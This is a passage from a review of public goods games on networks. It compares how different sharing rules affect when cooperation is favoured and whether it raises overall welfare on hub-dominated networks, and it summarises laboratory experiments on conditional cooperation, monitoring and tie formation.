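Proportional benefits alone do not give this protection. On the network of two joined hubs, pf-goods have the same critical ratio as ff-goods, because a leaf and a hub that compete for a vacant place receive equal benefits from the player who held it. With ten leaves per hub, the critical ratio is 0.46, but having everyone produce raises the total payoff only when b/c is above 0.52. At b = 0.5 and c = 1, each hub would earn 4.5 and each leaf would lose 0.5, so the total would be −1. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) also compared ff- and pf-goods,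 on networks with several layers, and found qualitatively the same conditions for cooperation.

### When contributors keep a share

The same test applies to the rules for shared pools. Under the focal-pool rule, a cooperator contributes 1 and gets back at most r. Under overlapping pools with a cost per game, it contributes 1 to each pool and gets back at most r from each. When r is below 1, cooperators therefore have negative payoffs under both rules, while defectors' payoffs are never negative. This is why Wang and Su's thresholds for joined stars fall to 1 but no lower.

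The other two rules lack this safeguard, because each leaf gives a large part of its contribution to the hub, while the hub splits its own into many small shares. The table shows when selection favours cooperation on a star with productivity below 1, under pairwise comparison with accumulated payoffs.

| Rule | Payoff if everyone contributes | Cooperation favoured below r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Focal-pool | r − 1 for everyone | never |
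| Split-output | higher for the hub | with 12 or more leaves |
| Overlapping pools, cost per game | (k + 1)(r − 1) | never |
| Overlapping pools, cost per individual | higher for the hub | with 19 or more leaves |

Under the split-output rule with death-birth updating, a network of two joined hubs, each with six leaves, has a critical productivity of 0.92. When everyone contributes at r = 0.95, each hub gains 2.09 and each leaf loses 0.41, so the network loses 0.7 overall. The share that contributors keep reduces the leaves' losses but doesn't prevent them, as in the four-leaf star at r = 1.2.

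Cooperation no longer lowers the total on these networks if players compare their earnings per neighbour. The critical ratio for ff-goods is then about 3.4 on two joined hubs with five leaves each, and it approaches 4 as the number of leaves grows. On a large star under pairwise comparison, it approaches 3. Cooperation that lowers the total therefore requires people to copy those who are richest overall, without adjusting for how many contacts contributed to their wealth.

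### Larger networks and the limits of the theory

Stars and rich clubs are extreme cases, but until recently critical ratios for real social networks were slow to calculate. A standard method took McAvoy 366 seconds to find the coalescence times on a random network of 150 players. A new algorithm took between three seconds and three minutes to find them on each of eight Facebook networks of 762 to 2,312 people. Researchers have to do this calculation only once per network and can then compare any number of goods on it.

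McAvoy also applied the method to an email network of 986 people and to 100 random rewirings that kept everyone's degree unchanged. For ff-, pp- and pf-goods, the critical ratio was about 5% higher in the real network than in the rewired ones. Degrees therefore account for most of the critical ratio in this network, and the pattern of who is linked to whom makes cooperation slightly harder.

All these thresholds assume weak selection. Strong selection could weaken the mechanism, as the rich club illustrates. If a competitor's fitness is e^(w × payoff), then in the example with leads of 3.5 and 1, the producing hub takes the other's place with probability 87% at w = 1, and the non-producing hub does so with probability 35%. At w = 10, both probabilities are above 99.9%, so the producing hub's larger lead no longer helps it.

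In *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, McAvoy and Wakeley (2020) let each newly copied strategy change at random with probability u, and counted producers as favoured if they made up more than half the population on average. The value of u affected both whether producers were favoured and how ff-goods compared with pp-goods. Simulations gave qualitatively similar results beyond the limit of weak selection. On a star or rich club, frequent random changes make leaves resemble their hub less, so a producing hub receives less from its leaves but still pays the full cost.

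The networks are also fixed, and each player either produces or doesn't. A leaf that loses 0.85 every round can't cut its link, look for another hub or contribute half as much. People who could do these things probably wouldn't stay in that position for long, though an employee or supplier with only one possible partner might.

### Cooperation as a measure of welfare

Most of the simulations on networks with hubs report the fraction of cooperators. Under a rule with unequal returns, this fraction can be 100% while most players are worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In the 2008 simulations with cost per individual, cooperators on scale-free networks began to survive at about r = 1.25. Cooperation raises the total payoff at this productivity, but some players can still lose. One example is a player whose two neighbours are both very large hubs, where the hubs' other neighbours also have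 two neighbours each. If everyone contributes, this player receives r/9 from its own pool and r/3 from each hub's pool, or 7r/9 altogether. It loses unless r is above 1.29, and it would need a higher r if the hubs' other neighbours had more links, because they would put less into each pool.

In populations without a network, too, a higher fraction of cooperators does not always mean higher welfare. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) simulated 50 players in a prisoner's dilemma, with an institution that paid to reward cooperators or punish defectors. They measured welfare as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. When each unit spent on punishment took three units from a defector, welfare was highest at about 80% cooperation, and harsher punishment lowered it. When each unit spent on rewards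 gave a cooperator only 0.7 units, welfare was highest at about 50% cooperation. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) applies this approach to public goods games as well.

In those models, the cost of the incentives causes the loss. On a rich club, the sharing rule alone is enough to cause it, and the total payoff does not show the full loss. At b = 2, the total for two hubs with five leaves each is 12, an average gain of 1 per player, but the median player loses 0.67.

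## What people do in networked public goods experiments

The imitation models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. People may follow other rules, so researchers have also had people play the game on networks and paid them according to their payoffs. Suri and Watts's experiment comes closest to directly testing a game in which returns depend on neighbourhood size.

### Five networks with equal degrees

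Suri and Watts recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each session put 24 people on a network where everyone had five neighbours, and they played ten rounds with the same neighbours. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed gave 0.4 points to the contributor and to each neighbour. A neighbourhood had six members, including the player, so the productivity r was 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. Contributing a point therefore left the player 0.6 points worse off and gave the neighbours 2 points in total. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had contributed.

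The networks ranged from separate groups of six to a random network. They differed only in how a player's neighbours were linked to each other and to everyone else, so all positions looked the same to the players.

| Network | Clustering | Average path length | Sessions without planted players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two separate halves of 12 | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 |
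| Ring of four tightly linked groups | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random, with equal degrees | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 |

Average contributions fell over the ten rounds and followed nearly the same path on every network. Suri and Watts compared the networks in each round with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the contributions and checks whether those from some networks tend to rank higher. They found no significant difference in any round, and the smallest p-value was 0.17, in round 8. But with only three to eight sessions per network, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

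In an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with 18 players and 80 rounds, Cassar reported significantly less cooperation on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. Suri and Watts point out that the gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end. Sessions that start high tend to stay high, so adding up the rounds makes a chance difference at the start look significant.

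The result counts against the common argument that conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, should do better in clustered networks, where a player's neighbours also encourage one another.

The result is a weaker test of the imitation models, because at r = 2.4 they favour defection on all five networks. For a connected network of 24 players with five neighbours each, the focal-pool rule gives a critical productivity of 3.67 under death-birth updating and 7.67 under pairwise comparison, both with weak selection. Neither value depends on clustering, which affects the death-birth threshold only when pools overlap. The experiment also provides no evidence about hubs, because every player had the same degree.

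### Planted cooperators and defectors

Suri and Watts considered two explanations for their result, either that people are not conditional cooperators or that they are but clustering does not help them. To test these, they ran 30 sessions in which a computer controlled four of the 24 players and contributed either 10 points or nothing in every round. They did not tell the participants about these planted players, and nearly every participant had exactly one as a neighbour.

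The other 20 players contributed more when the planted players cooperated and less when they defected, so the first explanation fails. Later evidence also points to conditional cooperation. In *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, Caria and Fafchamps (2017) asked farmers in India how much they would give at the centre of a star network for each possible average contribution by their neighbours. The most common answer was to match the average.

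The second explanation fits the data better. Planted players had about the same effect in the separate groups of six as on the random network, which had less than a tenth as many triangles. Two neighbours of a planted player gave more similar amounts if they were also linked to each other. This meant higher contributions around a cooperator but lower ones around a defector, so clustering did not raise the average.

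A further 20 sessions tested how far cooperation spreads. The researchers planted four cooperators in two adjacent pairs, leaving some participants two steps from the nearest one. These participants gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in sessions without planted players, so the influence reached only direct neighbours.

People with two planted cooperators as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby tempts people to free-ride. Subsidising a few cooperators should therefore raise contributions more if they are spread out. When the planted cooperators were spread out, each extra point they gave brought between 0.80 and 1.38 extra points from the other players, depending on the network.

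Fowler and Christakis claimed in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (2009) that cooperation spreads from one person to others up to three steps away. They used data from an experiment that reshuffled groups after every round and never matched two people twice. Suri and Watts reply that distance in such data partly measures time, because someone who meets a generous group may stay generous in the next round, with new partners. This shows generosity can persist and affect new partners, but not that it spreads along a chain of people who keep the same neighbours.

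### Unequal returns on a ring

People on a network may also face different returns in different pools. In *Voluntary Cooperation in Local Public Goods Provision* (Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2015), eight people on a ring each played two separate games, one with each neighbour. Each player received 9 units for each game and chose the two contributions independently. In the main version, a player got back 0.6 per unit in the left-hand pool and 0.8 per unit in the right-hand pool. One player's right-hand pool was the next player's left-hand pool, so the two members of every pool received different returns from it.

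| Return per unit (left, right) | Average contribution per game, out of 9 | Decisions to give nothing on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 2.59 | 24% |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 2.99 | 29% |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 3.48 | 15% |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 3.87 | 17% |

A self-interested player gives nothing in any of these versions. If people responded to each return separately, contributions in the mixed version would fall midway between those in the first and last rows, at about 3.23, but they were higher. On the right, people gave only 0.15 less than players who had a return of 0.8 on both sides. On the left, they gave 0.65 more than players who had 0.6 on both sides. Angelovski and colleagues conclude that people dislike treating two neighbours differently and raise the lower contribution towards the higher one.

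The people on the ring could treat their two pools differently but largely did not. This makes it more plausible that a cooperator treats all its pools alike, as is usually assumed, which matters for networks where pool sizes differ.

In *Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?*, Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2018) used the same ring but gave two of the eight members lower returns, 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The average contribution fell from 3.48 to 2.86. The two disadvantaged members contributed 2.22 on average, their direct neighbours 2.77 and everyone else 3.38. Much as in the sessions with planted players, the drop was large among direct neighbours and small beyond them.

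A different disadvantage, lack of information, had a wider effect. Two members who were not told their neighbours' contributions or their own earnings gave 3.01, but members who were not next to them gave only 2.74. This may not be contagion, because everyone knew that two uninformed people were on the ring, and anyone could suspect that a neighbour was one of them and would not notice free-riding. Still, contributions in the first round were no lower than on the ordinary ring, so the decline developed during play.

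### Who can see and punish whom

Network structure had a clearer effect when it determined what people could observe. In Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010), *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*, groups of four shared a single pool that returned 0.4 tokens to each member for every token contributed. The network determined whose contributions a player could see and whose earnings the player could reduce, paying half a token for each token taken away. The 264 students played 15 rounds with 25 tokens per round, and the groups changed after every round.

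Carpenter and colleagues compared four connected networks, in which a chain of monitoring led from every player to every other, with four that were not connected. After adjustment for other features, people gave about five tokens more on the connected networks. Contributions averaged 60% of the endowment when each player could monitor only the next one around a circle, compared with 56% when everyone could monitor everyone else. But players who could all monitor each other punished less severely, so they kept more of their earnings than players on most other networks.

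The comparison does not isolate the effect of connectedness, because each of the four disconnected networks had at least one player whom nobody monitored, and such players tended to give little. On a line where each player monitored the next, the unmonitored first player gave 20% of the endowment. Each additional person who could monitor a player was associated with that player giving about 3.5 more tokens.

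People also responded to links between other players. Players who monitored one person and were monitored by one person gave 60% on the circle, 49% at the edge of a star and 27% on the line. In Suri and Watts's experiment, by contrast, people in similar positions behaved similarly. One likely reason is that all four players in the monitoring experiment shared the same pool, so an unmonitored free-rider reduced everyone's earnings, while a free-rider in Suri and Watts's networks directly affected only five others.

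### Networks with unequal degrees

A few experiments have included hubs, but their returns to contributors do not fall with degree. Caria and Fafchamps used a star with one centre and seven leaves in 49 sessions with 381 farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Each farmer had three 50-rupee notes, and each contributed note paid 60% or 80% of its value to the contributor and to each neighbour. At the higher rate, contributing a note cost the centre a net 10 rupees and brought the leaves 280 in total, while a leaf's note brought others only 40.

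Despite this difference, people gave about half their notes in either position. The groups achieved about 50% of the possible gains, and would have achieved 82% if the centre had always given everything. Caria and Fafchamps also told some groups how much their members expected the centre to give. More people then matched that expectation, but average contributions did not rise, because about as many people had overestimated the expectation as had underestimated it.

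In *Theory and Experiments on a Local Public Goods Game*, Zhang and He (2021) found that hubs gave more than less connected players. Each extra unit cost the contributor more than the last, and a self-interested player would give 10 units at any position in the network. On a star with three leaves, the centre gave 17.0 units on average and the leaves gave 11.9. Zhang and He found that concern for neighbours' total earnings explained these choices better than self-interest or a dislike of inequality.

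When contributions are substitutes, hubs tend to free-ride. In *Fairness Concerns Revisited*, Rezaei Khavas, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2014) tested Bramoullé and Kranton's model with diminishing returns on several four-player networks. Well-connected players typically relied on their neighbours' contributions. About 80% of the subjects behaved as if they cared little or not at all about other people's payoffs. The outcome resembles the stable equilibrium on the star, in which the leaves provide everything.

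These results are compatible because the hubs faced different incentives. In Zhang and He's game, a player's gain from contributing does not depend on what others give, unlike in the game with diminishing returns, so concern for others can push contributions above the selfish level. Hubs may also behave differently when players choose their own links. In *Superstars Need Social Benefits*, Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2013) found that large groups formed star networks whose centres gave more than the single-round equilibrium implies, provided that players gained from having others link to them.

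*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses data from the largest of these experiments, which used the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, 625 people played on a square lattice and 604 on a network where people had 2 to 16 neighbours. Each person played with all their neighbours for 52 rounds. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported about the same level of cooperation on both networks.

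No experiment seems to have divided returns by degree on a network where degrees differ. An experiment could use the four-leaf star. At r = 1.5, a contributor's own return would be 0.75 at a leaf but only 0.30 at the hub, under both the focal-pool and the split-output rules. A similar drop in the return sharply reduced cooperation in the experiment by Shank and colleagues, so hubs might well contribute less than leaves.

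Concern for others could have the opposite effect, but only under the focal-pool rule, where a unit from the hub would create 3.3 units for the whole group and a unit from a leaf about 1.05. Under the split-output rule, both would create 1.5. A hub's own return is the same under both rules, so comparing hubs' contributions under each would show how much people care about the total they create.

### Learning from one's own payoff

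Some modellers have replaced imitation with rules closer to what people do in experiments. Tomassini and Antonioni (2020), in *Public Goods Games on Coevolving Social Network Models*, assume that players know only their own contributions and earnings. Each player contributes the same fraction of its endowment to every pool it belongs to, in steps of a quarter. A player who gets back at least as much as it put in is equally likely to raise its contribution by one step or keep it the same. A player who gets back less lowers its contribution.

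In simulations with 500 players and an average of six neighbours, contributions started at about half the endowment. On fixed networks, they fell to about 10% at low productivities and rose to 100% when r was above 2.2. Tomassini and Antonioni also tried averages of four and 12 neighbours and found that group size made little difference. For imitators under weak selection, by contrast, the critical productivity rises steadily with the number of neighbours.

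Under the sharing rule, a player of any degree is satisfied when r times the average contribution in its pools is at least its own contribution. If others give half on average, someone who gives everything breaks even at r = 2, which is close to the simulated threshold. So the threshold depends heavily on how much people give at the start.

This fits the finding that network structure had no significant effect. However, at r = 2.4, contributions in the model rise to the maximum, whereas Suri and Watts saw them fall. Their participants could see what each neighbour gave, and people who see others free-riding may give less despite breaking even. Tomassini and Antonioni designed their rule for experiments that hide this information.

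The 2016 analysis of the large prisoner's dilemma experiment instead fits a model in which people balance their own payoff against conformity to a norm. This rule could explain why contributions fall among people who can see their neighbours. It could also weaken the influence of a successful hub, as it does in the simulations with conformity.

### Cutting and forming ties

Tomassini and Antonioni also let a dissatisfied player cut its link to the group where it earned least and link to a random player, instead of lowering its contribution. When players chose this option half the time, average contributions at r = 1.8 settled at about 40% of the endowment instead of falling to about 10%. When they chose it 80% of the time, contributions rose above 50% at the same productivity. Cutting a link lets a contributor get away from free-riders without giving less to everyone else.

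In *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025) studied which ties people choose. They ran 20 games, each with six people and seven rounds. A cooperator paid 50 units for each neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, while a defector paid nothing. After every round, the software picked five pairs at random. In each pair, either person could end an existing tie, but both had to agree to form a new one. Participants could see their neighbours' latest choices and wealth, and which of their neighbours were tied to each other.

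Ando and colleagues estimated the odds of forming and keeping a tie, holding other features of the network constant. Compared with a cooperator and a defector, two cooperators had 2.9 times the odds of forming a tie and 5.3 times the odds of keeping one. People also preferred neighbours of similar wealth. The odds of forming a tie fell by about 23% for each triangle it would complete, but triangles had no clear effect on whether people kept a tie.

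People sorted themselves by behaviour but did not seek out clusters, although clustering helps imitators cooperate in some models. The games had no version with fixed ties, so they do not show whether being able to choose neighbours raised cooperation.

The payoff rule probably affected these choices too. Benefits and costs were proportional to the number of neighbours, so a tie between two cooperators earned each of them 50 units however many ties they already had. Under the focal-pool rule, a player's return depends on the average contribution in the neighbourhood, and a new neighbour raises that return only by giving more than the average. People in generous neighbourhoods therefore have little reason to add ties.
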